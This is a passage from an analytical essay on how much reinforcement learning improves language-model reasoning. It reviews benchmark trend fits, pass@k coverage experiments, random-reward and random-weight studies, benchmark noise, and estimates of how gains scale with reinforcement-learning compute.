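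DeepSeek's V3, R1 and R1-0528 very probably share one base model. Their software horizons are 18, 27 and 31 minutes, with intervals that overlap almost completely. Two rounds of post-training greatly raised the AIME score, but they raised the estimated horizon only by a factor of 1.7, and the true gain may be zero. V3's earlier training in reasoning and DeepSeek's shortage of software engineering tasks partly explain the small gain. Even so, the big increases on the tasks closest to AI research come from OpenAI's models, for which the evidence about the base model is weaker.

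### Did progress as a whole speed up?

If reinforcement learning on existing base models was a new source of progress, the record for the whole field should show the pace of progress changing around the end of 2024. It does, though the timing is not exactly as expected.

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best index scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the top score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. The interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September.

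The break may have come out in April because the method forced the two lines to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump. To reach o1's score without a jump, the line had to start climbing early. The April date therefore may not count against reasoning models as the cause, although it appears to.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including one that allowed for a jump, to four measures of progress and compared how well each predicted later models. On three of the measures (the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score), a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best overall. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did about as well on any single measure, so the evidence for a speed-up is much stronger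 than the evidence for its exact form.

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 index points a year and ordinary models by 6. When o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for ordinary models, which is about nine months of progress at the ordinary rate. Growth in METR's revised time horizons sped up similarly, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

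Epoch AI points out that developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and long written reasoning within the same few months, so a trend line cannot show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Base models were also improving. GPT-4.1 scores 8.7 index points higher than the GPT-4o of eleven months earlier, although reasoning models may have helped to train it. Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, regardless of its base model. The 14 points a year therefore combine gains from new pretraining and new post-training. They are an upper bound on what a pretraining-free loop would have achieved with the same effort, unless developers would have made faster progress by using the pretraining compute for post-training.

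### How broad the gains were

Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts on every benchmark in its collection with results for both. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. On most of the others, the reasoning models scored more than five percentage points higher. These gains were unusually broad, since earlier post-training techniques had often helped with only a narrow set of tasks.

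Two of the flat benchmarks are GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and Lech Mazur's Writing benchmark, which asks for creative fiction. The obvious explanation for the writing result is that nobody can check the quality of a short story automatically, so reinforcement learning has little reward signal to train on. That doesn't explain the GeoBench result, because a location is easy to check. Epoch AI suggests that models may be limited there by how well they understand images, and that developers have put less effort into that task than into mathematics.

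Neither explanation predicts the results reliably. Reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, another test that uses images. They also lead on AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open-ended questions. On that test, o1 and o3-mini both beat GPT-4.5, despite its reputation for good writing.

The figure of one tenth also makes reasoning models look better than they are. Researchers prefer tests with clear answers because they are easy to mark, and such tasks suit RLVR. A collection of benchmarks therefore contains far more checkable work than most jobs do. Epoch AI acknowledges this selection bias. The index and METR's horizons have the same problem because they also depend largely on automatically scored tasks.

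Epoch AI found no speed-up on one of the four measures, WeirdML V2, which tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code for unusual problems in five attempts without outside tools. A single straight line best fitted the results from before and after reasoning models appeared. The data include only about a year of models from before the change, so a modest acceleration could have been missed. But writing machine-learning code is close to what a self-improving system would have to do, and WeirdML V2 resembled recent reinforcement learning tasks least of the four measures.

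METR also reports that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. The people it timed on the tasks had no more background knowledge than the agents, so a two-hour task is one that a new contractor could do in two hours, and an experienced employee might need much less time.

In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These models were much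 newer than o3, so two further years of work had not closed the gap between tasks a program can mark and tasks that need judgement.

### Better training or longer thinking?

A reasoning model has had more training than its base model and also writes a much longer chain of thought. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the initial gain came from the longer chain of thought. In his example, training raised the score noticeably with the number of reasoning tokens held fixed. It also let the model make good use of a chain of thought about 30 times as long, which raised the score much more.

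Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without an "extended thinking" mode. Switching from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking and then turning the mode on gave roughly equal compute-equivalent gains, which multiply together. If the total gain were 10×, each step would contribute about 3.2×.

The two analyses differ in how they divide the gains between training and thinking. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, and Epoch AI counts the benefit of the extra tokens as training. Ord holds length fixed, so he would count it as thinking. He finds that 100 times as much inference compute typically raises a model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each factor of ten. At that rate, doubling or tripling the length could add 9 to 14 points.

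The Claude comparison also includes everything else Anthropic changed between the two releases, probably the base model too. Ord compares test scores, while Epoch AI compares factors of compute, and equal factors can correspond to very different numbers of points on an S-shaped curve. Ord's comparison more cleanly measures what training adds at a given length.

Much of the gain still depended on training. A model without reinforcement learning cannot get the same benefit just by thinking 30 times as long. Majority voting did not close the gap for GPT-4o or for Mistral's chat model, and the reasoning models had to learn to use one long chain well. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning "unlocked" the longer chains. Training at the old length gives a small gain, as do extra tokens without training, but the two together give a large one, so any division of that large gain between them is partly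 arbitrary.

The split matters more for cost. By Ord's rough estimate, reinforcement learning added about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, whereas a chain of thought 30 times as long makes every answer about 30 times as expensive. A company pays for the training once, but for the longer thinking every time somebody uses the model. Longer thinking would also limit AI systems doing AI research on a fixed number of chips. If each answer takes 30 times the computation, the chips can produce only a thirtieth as many answers, and the improvement in quality has to make up for the loss.

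### How much of this could be noise?

AIME appears in almost every announcement, but one year's competition has only 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the like-for-like gain of 13 points from o1 to the o3 preview means four more problems solved.

Two kinds of chance affect such a score. The first is the randomness in a model's answers. Suppose a model always solves 15 of the 30 problems, never solves 5, and has an even chance on each of the other 10. Its average score is 67%, but a single run will typically miss that by √(10 × 0.25)/30, or about 5 points. Changing only the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, can therefore produce an apparent gain of five or ten points in the same model. Averaging 64 runs reduces the typical error to about 0.7 points.

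The second is the choice of problems, and repeating the same exam doesn't reduce its effect. For a model that scores about 75%, a different set of 30 equally hard problems could easily move the score by up to 8 points. For GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the equivalent figure is about 3 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that scores on mathematics benchmarks depend on the random seed, sampling settings, prompt wording, and even the hardware and software that run the model. When they retested recent methods under standard conditions, reinforcement learning gave only modest improvements, far below the published claims. It often overfitted to small tests such as AIME 2024, while supervised fine-tuning generalised better.

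Those methods mostly involved small open models, and the reported gains ranged from a few points to perhaps twenty. The retests are a good reason to distrust much of the academic literature on reinforcement learning, but not the main cases. o1's 65-point gain on AIME is about eight times the error from the choice of problems, and R1-Zero's 62-point gain is nearly as large. R1 also kept its lead over V3 on AIME 2025, a different set of problems.

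The smaller differences are much less reliable. R1's lead of 0.6 points over o1 on AIME 2024 is a fifth of one problem and doesn't show which model is better at mathematics. Olmo 3.1's gain of 3.8 points from its longer training run is about one problem, which is more than the variation between repeated tests. But 30 problems are too few to show how much of the gain would carry over to another exam.

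## Controlled experiments: new abilities or more reliable use of old ones

The largest gains are far too large to be noise, but an average score cannot show whether training gave a model new abilities or only made its existing ones more reliable. A loop that improves models without further pretraining could not continue for long if it only made existing abilities more reliable. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to tell the two effects apart in small open models, because they can sample both the base and trained versions hundreds or thousands of times on the same problems.

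### Where the pass@k curves cross

Yue and colleagues published the central experiment in April 2025. For mathematics, they compared five base models with versions of each that other groups had trained by RLVR. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, a 7B Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME 2024. The researchers sampled 128 to 1,024 answers per problem and gave the base and trained versions the same prompt, with no worked examples.

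The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Two models known for strong AIME results, one of them trained with DAPO, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models still overtook them with more attempts. Base models also overtook trained ones in tests of programming and of geometry problems with pictures.

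The base and trained models solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

A model's average success rate can rise while its coverage, the share of problems it can solve at all, falls. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 5% of attempts. After training, the model solves problem A in 90% of attempts but never solves problem B.

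| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@14 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 51% | nearly 100% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The base model's chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which passes 50% at the fourteenth attempt. The trained model is nine times as likely as the base model to solve a problem on the first attempt, but half as likely to solve one within 256 attempts. This measure also doesn't reliably distinguish a lost ability from a very rare one. If the trained model still solved problem B once in 10,000 attempts, it would have only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256.

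Yue and colleagues also trained the 7B model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and measured it as training went on.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

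The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement on new problems and reduced coverage by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only three on new ones, and coverage of new problems fell by more than four points. By then the model had trained on the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, so this looks like overfitting. Some of the drop in coverage may therefore come from the small training set rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

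The trained model's coverage is lower than the base model's partly because training concentrates probability on the answers it rewards, which leaves less for unusual ones. When Yue and colleagues sampled the trained model more randomly, until its answers varied as much as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed lower. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

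With all six, the trained 7B model solved far fewer new problems on its first attempt (24–28%) than its base model could solve within 256 attempts (69%). Training could therefore have improved this model much further without adding new abilities, by making it more reliable on problems the base model could already solve.

### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer to 64% of the problems. Models do not guess this way, but a base model's high pass@1024 on AIME may still include correct answers that it reached through bad reasoning.

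Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the 7B model could sometimes answer without any working, then checked by hand the solutions to the remaining problems it solved in under 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model had one for four of six. On GSM8K, the counts were 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. The samples are small, but the programming results support the findings, because a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

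Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, ran a larger test that counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. An 8B model distilled from R1-0528 checked the reasoning in each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its DAPO-trained version, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its lead was larger on AIME 2025, which was held after Alibaba had trained the base model.

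They also explain mathematically why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. The argument mainly assumes that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound, and that sound solutions give the right answer 90% of the time and faulty ones 10%. The mean reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Under GRPO, the average advantage is then (0.9 − 0.26)/0.44, or about +1.46, for a sound solution and (0.1 − 0.26)/0.44, or about −0.36, for a faulty one. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

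This argument concerns reasoning that the model already produces sometimes, so it is consistent with Yue and colleagues' account. The AIME gap at 1,024 attempts is harder to reconcile with that account, but it depends on the marking model. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this model is fallible, and they checked its marking by hand on some of the hardest problems. A marker distilled from R1 might also be biased toward the long, explicit solutions that reinforcement learning encourages.

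The trained model gained nothing on Minerva even under the stricter measure. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because it was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes many physics problems and free-form answers. Lucky guesses are thus a good reason to discount the crossing on AIME, but they do not explain the crossings on Minerva and in programming.

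### Why reliability counts

Yue and colleagues say that pass@k does not measure practical usefulness. A correct solution among 256 attempts is useful only if there is a way to identify it. A programmer with a good set of tests can check every attempt, though this takes 256 times the compute. Someone who wants a research plan or a diagnosis has no such test and would receive 256 conflicting answers.

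Reliability also compounds over long tasks. If a task has ten steps in a row, each as hard as problem A, with no checks in between, the trained model completes all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The base model, at 5% per step, succeeds about once in ten trillion tries. A gain in single-step reliability can therefore determine whether an AI agent working alone for hours can complete its task.

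### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues gave another reply in May 2025 in *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning). They argued that earlier models had trained for too few steps to explore, and on one subject, usually mathematics. They took a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it for much longer and on more varied tasks. To keep the run from stalling, they periodically replaced the reference copy used in the drift penalty, as DeepSeek had done for R1-Zero. They reported new reasoning patterns and wider coverage, though coverage fell on some tasks.

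*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, later tested ProRL's models more stringently. It gave the trained model and its starting model up to 16,384 attempts per question, then compared which questions each had solved at least once. Across 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model had missed and missed 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the net loss is real. The loss of 127 questions is about 5% of those the starting model could solve.

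The results differ a great deal between tasks:

- **Hard graph colouring:** The share solved on the first attempt rose from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Training made the model far more reliable without adding coverage.
- **Counting legs:** On a puzzle about the total number of legs in a group of animals, first-attempt accuracy rose from 4% to 28%. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model solved 40% and the trained one 30%.
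- **BoxNet:** On this puzzle and two others, the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried.

Gains and losses were closer to balance in two 14B models. A model from Nvidia, which also developed the ProRL models, gained 8 questions and lost 23. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 16 and lost 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with SFT on the same 7B base model and the same problems. SFT kept or widened coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning led 41% to 36% with one attempt, but SFT led 67% to 55% with 256 attempts. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a model can learn new solutions by imitation. Further training on a fixed base model therefore does not always narrow coverage.

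Whether an ability is new is also a matter of degree. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so strictly speaking the base model could produce any solution. Wu and colleagues therefore ask only whether a solution appears within a stated number of attempts. If the base model would need about a million attempts to find a solution and the trained model needs about ten, training has created an ability for every practical purpose.

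### Experiments that find both effects

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning widened coverage on some tasks and narrowed it on others. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet puzzles, which the Qwen model rarely solved before training, its pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, even though its pass@1 fell.

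The training data could also reverse the effect. Coverage on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, moved in opposite directions when the Qwen model trained on mathematics alone and when Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems.

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared 16 answers from the Qwen base model with 16 from the trained model on each of 240 questions. A language model grouped the answers by strategy, separating an exhaustive search from an algebraic shortcut, for example. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 base model answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a much faster binary search.

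The 12.7% is an upper limit on new strategies, and probably a loose one. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, sixteen answers will miss it in 44% of cases. Cheng and colleagues explain their results as a change in how often the model chooses each strategy, which does not require new strategies. Such a change can raise or lower coverage. If a rare strategy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, pass@1024 on that problem is about 10%. If training makes the strategy 20 times as common, pass@1024 rises to 87%. On other problems, training may favour strategies that do not work, which lowers coverage.

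Ordinary RLVR still learns nothing directly from problems that the model never solves, because a group of wrong answers offers no contrast. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to fix this with a small amount of outside help. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Sample the model up to 256 times on every training problem, to find those that it solves only rarely or not at all.
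2. Choose ten rarely solved problems and ten that lie just out of reach, have a teacher write worked solutions, and fine-tune the model on these 20 examples.
3. Run ordinary GRPO on problems chosen to match the model's new level.

The experiment consisted of three rounds of training on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, the method raised pass@256 across three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases across the five models, a base model could not solve a problem in 256 attempts, and the method made 226 of these solvable. In about 38 other cases, the base model could solve the problem but the trained model could not.

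The average for ordinary RLVR hides large differences between models. RLVR raised pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for Llama 3.1 8B, so reinforcement learning neither always widens coverage nor always narrows it.

The starting scores also look oddly low. The R1-distilled 8B model solved 0% of AIME 2024 on the first attempt and under 17% in 256 attempts, yet Wen and colleagues used the same model to mark AIME solutions. The test conditions, perhaps a tight limit on answer length, seem to have held the models well below their normal level, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.

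Even so, the result suggests that a few dozen well-chosen examples can let a model learn from problems it could not learn from before. Cai and colleagues got their examples from a stronger teacher model. A frontier developer has no stronger model to use, so it would have to get examples from human experts or from its own model, given far more time per problem.

### Gains from random rewards

Training with random rewards tests whether a model improves by learning which solutions work, because those rewards contain no information about that. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards,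 and that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025.

The most worrying explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment and found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama. It also reports that the usual chat prompt badly lowers the Qwen base model's score, so part of any measured gain comes from the model adapting to that prompt. Alibaba's chat version of the model, which did not have this problem, gained very little.

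Memory alone does not explain how random rewards can change a model in a consistent direction, since random updates should cancel out. One proposal is that clipping, which limits how far each update can move a probability, prevents this cancellation and strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. For this model, that meant reasoning in the style of computer code, which suits mathematics problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's answers are, though according to the paper, its training data probably did not overlap with Qwen's. However, *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards.

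*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a simpler account of how this could happen: if a prompt already leads a model to do something useful, some random updates will strengthen that behaviour. In its experiments, an OLMo 2 model received coin-toss rewards while training on meaningless strings of tokens, either alone or below an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The results differed sharply between the two versions, and the pattern was the same for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models.

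The mechanism is still disputed, but a gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5 model is poor evidence that the training taught it anything. The contamination also affects the pass@k experiments. A base model that has memorised a problem will produce the answer if it has enough attempts, which makes its coverage look wider than its reasoning ability. Many of Yue and colleagues' results come from Qwen2.5 models on older benchmarks, so they probably understate what reinforcement learning added. However, the pass@k curves for Llama 3.1 8B also crossed, and contamination is a much weaker explanation there.

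### Gains from random weight changes and voting

In March 2026, Gan and Isola's *Neural Thickets* tested a method that involves no gradual learning. They made up to 5,000 variants of a model, each by adding small random numbers to all of the original weights. They scored each variant on a small set of training problems, kept the best 50 and had those vote on every test question. On models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO with the same training compute.

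Gan and Isola conclude that many small changes to a well-pretrained model's weights make it better at one task and often worse at others. The share of small changes that help grows with model size. The method barely helps very small models and fails completely without pretraining, which supports the view that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability and that later training only has to find helpful weights close to the pretrained ones.

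The comparison with GRPO needs care, because the random method used 50 answers per question and GRPO used one. PPO and GRPO also scored substantially higher when they could vote. Gan and Isola broke down the random method's newly correct answers on GSM8K for a 3B model. In 19.0% of the test set, the original model had found the answer but written it in the wrong format, and in only 12.3% had it got the problem wrong. GRPO's gain on this test was a similar mixture.

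In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) then showed that the weights need not change. They kept the model frozen and gave each copy a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. As before, they chose the best 50 copies on a small set of problems and combined their answers by vote. The table gives results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with a plain vote over 50 ordinary samples for comparison.

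| Test | One answer | Random weight changes | Random token preferences | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

On the mathematics tests, a plain vote produced most or all of the gain from random weight changes. Choosing good copies mattered more on chemistry and for weaker models, whose unselected answers are too unreliable for voting to work well. The gains are not evidence that useful specialists exist near the pretrained weights, though Dufour and colleagues do not rule this out.

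A gain of 10 to 20 points from reinforcement learning on these benchmarks may therefore be no more than voting would achieve on the same model without that training. The trained model still takes less compute to use, since it needs one answer instead of 50. But Gan and Isola also avoided the need for 50 answers by fine-tuning a 1.5B model on answers from its best 50 variants. On GSM8K, the resulting single model scored 74.9%, up from 58.8% and close to the 76.4% that the 50 variants had reached by voting.

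### From small models to frontier runs

Nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, because larger runs cost too much for most research groups. The training was also short. Yue and colleagues' own 450-step run used about 460,000 graded answers of up to 8,192 tokens each, and Cheng and colleagues used about 1.6 million answers. R1-Zero started from a far larger model and was trained on 5.3 million answers, with much higher length limits.

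Some of the findings should hold for models of any size. A group of answers that are all wrong gives GRPO no signal, however large the model, and training that favours common solutions will tend to crowd out rare ones. The GPQA Diamond scores for o1-preview and o1 fit this pattern, since more training improved single answers but not the majority vote.

Explanations that involve no learning, such as format, memory or sampling, may account for the small gains common in academic work, but they fit the main cases of 2024 and 2025 less well. Those gains are several times larger and appear on problems that the models could not have seen. Voting did not bring GPT-4o close to o1 on AIME, or Mistral's chat model close to Magistral Medium. Random rewards did almost nothing for scores on AIME 2025, where R1 kept its large lead over the V3 chat model.

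These comparisons leave open whether the large base models could have found the same solutions in thousands of attempts. The most relevant evidence for models that large comes from Composer 2, whose best score over several attempts rose along with its average. Cursor trained it on software tasks in which the model acts, sees the result and tries again, the kind of training that Yue and colleagues suggest might take models beyond their base. But several attempts are far fewer than the hundreds at which the curves for small models often crossed, so the result shows wider coverage only at the numbers of attempts that Cursor tested.

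## Scaling studies: how gains grow with reinforcement learning compute

The pass@k experiments mostly used short training runs, so they provide little information about the gains from using ten or a hundred times more compute for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's two training charts were the first public evidence on this. In October 2025, Ord compared their slopes with the slope of OpenAI's inference chart and concluded that scores rise much more slowly with training compute than with inference compute.

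### Reading the slopes of OpenAI's charts

| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME score | Points per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, training | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, training | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |

Ord read the factor of 100 off the unnumbered axes of the o1 charts. A later version of Ord's essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, includes a copy of the charts with relative numbers that OpenAI added, and these confirm the factor.

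The last column can be used to compare training compute with inference compute. Ten times the training compute adds about 15.5 points, while ten times the inference compute adds 30, so matching the training gain takes 10^(15.5/30), or about 3.3, times the inference compute. Ord rounds this to a rule that 10 times the reinforcement learning compute gives the same gain as 3 times the tokens. Climbing from 20% to 80% by training alone takes 10^(60/15.5), or about 7,400, times the training compute, which he rounds to 10,000.

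OpenAI's product charts are roughly consistent with the rule. o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 for the same score, and o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. Neither comparison is a strong test, however. The released o3 probably had a newer base model than o1, which would account for some of its advantage. OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, so Ord can only note that another tenfold increase would fit the rule.

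Ord's best-known estimate is that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cites two estimates, one from a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and one from Epoch AI, that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does, six instead of three, which gives the millionfold increase.

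The slopes are measurements, but they come from one company and one mathematics exam. The exchange rate between pretraining and inference compute comes from other settings, and Ord calls the combined figure an educated guess. That figure depends heavily on the exchange rate. If 100 times the inference compute were enough to match 100 times the pretraining compute, the figure would be 10,000 instead of a million.

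The argument about cost depends only on the slopes. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute, a 9% increase. Once the two stages use equal compute, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a factor of 5.5. In October, Ord expected the leading developers to have one more tenfold increase that would add little to total compute. In the November version, he allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

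### Replies to the millionfold estimate

One of several objections readers raised to the essay online was that extra thinking can't always substitute for training. If a model levels off at 60% however long it thinks, it can't match a better-trained model that reaches 80%, so the exchange rate between thinking and training no longer holds. Ord accepted this but replied that the gain still depends on paying for longer chains of thought.

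Ord had linked the shallow slope to how little a model learns from each reward. Per unit of compute, it gets less than a ten-thousandth of the information it gets from predicting text. Another reader pointed out that a constant inefficiency doesn't change the slope on a logarithmic axis. If the score is a + b × log₁₀ C, dividing the compute C by 10,000 lowers every score by 4b but leaves the line just as steep. The line flattens only if training becomes less efficient as it goes on.

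Longer answers would have that effect. The length of R1-Zero's answers grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope. Ord accepted this as at least part of the explanation.

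It also suggests that developers could reduce the problem by limiting the length of answers during training. The same reader guessed that the true penalty relative to pretraining was a power of 1.5 to 2, whereas Ord's estimate implies a power of 3. A gain equal to one GPT generation would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, rather than a million times more. This is also a guess, but it shows how uncertain the millionfold figure is. The conclusion about cost still holds, because even a thousandfold increase is out of reach once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining.

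### A curve with a ceiling

No model can score above 100%, so a straight line on a logarithmic axis has to bend eventually. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- **R(C)** is the expected pass rate after training compute C, on problems kept out of training.
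- **R₀** is the pass rate at the start of reinforcement learning.
- **A** is the ceiling, which the curve approaches with unlimited compute.
- **C_mid** is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- **B** sets how steeply the curve rises.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, about four times as many as R1-Zero, and ran on newer chips. Most runs took an 8-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned (SFT) to write long reasoning and trained it with reinforcement learning on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held out 1,000 of these problems and sampled 16 answers to each every 100 steps.

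The next table applies the formula to two of their runs, which differ in how many answers went into each update. The constants are theirs, but the starting pass rate of 30% is an assumption.

| GPU-hours | Standard batch (A = 0.610, B = 1.92, C_mid = 2,542) | Larger batch (A = 0.645, B = 1.70, C_mid = 10,909) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 42.0% | 31.8% |
| 4,000 | 51.8% | 35.3% |
| 8,000 | 57.9% | 42.8% |
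| 16,000 | 60.1% | 52.7% |
| 32,000 | 60.8% | 59.7% |
| 64,000 | 60.9% | 62.9% |

At 8,000 GPU-hours, for example, (2,542/8,000)^1.92 is 0.111 for the standard batch, so the model has made 1/1.111, or 90%, of its total 31-point gain and reached 57.9%. Doubling the compute from there adds about two points, and doubling it again adds less than one.

The standard batch is far ahead at 8,000 GPU-hours, so a developer who compared the two settings at that point would choose it and end up with the worse model. Developers can use the formula to catch this early by estimating each setting's ceiling from the first part of a run.

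Khatri and colleagues tested the method on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours with the larger batch. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the second half of the run followed the forecast closely. This test was easier than it sounds, because on the fitted curve the model had already made 93% of its gain by the halfway point, and the second half could add at most about three percentage points. A forecast for a larger model, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, also held up. That was a harder test because about a tenth of the gain was still to come at 16,000 hours.

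The predicted ceiling depended on the choice of curve. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the first half of the long run, but the pass rate levelled off near 65%.

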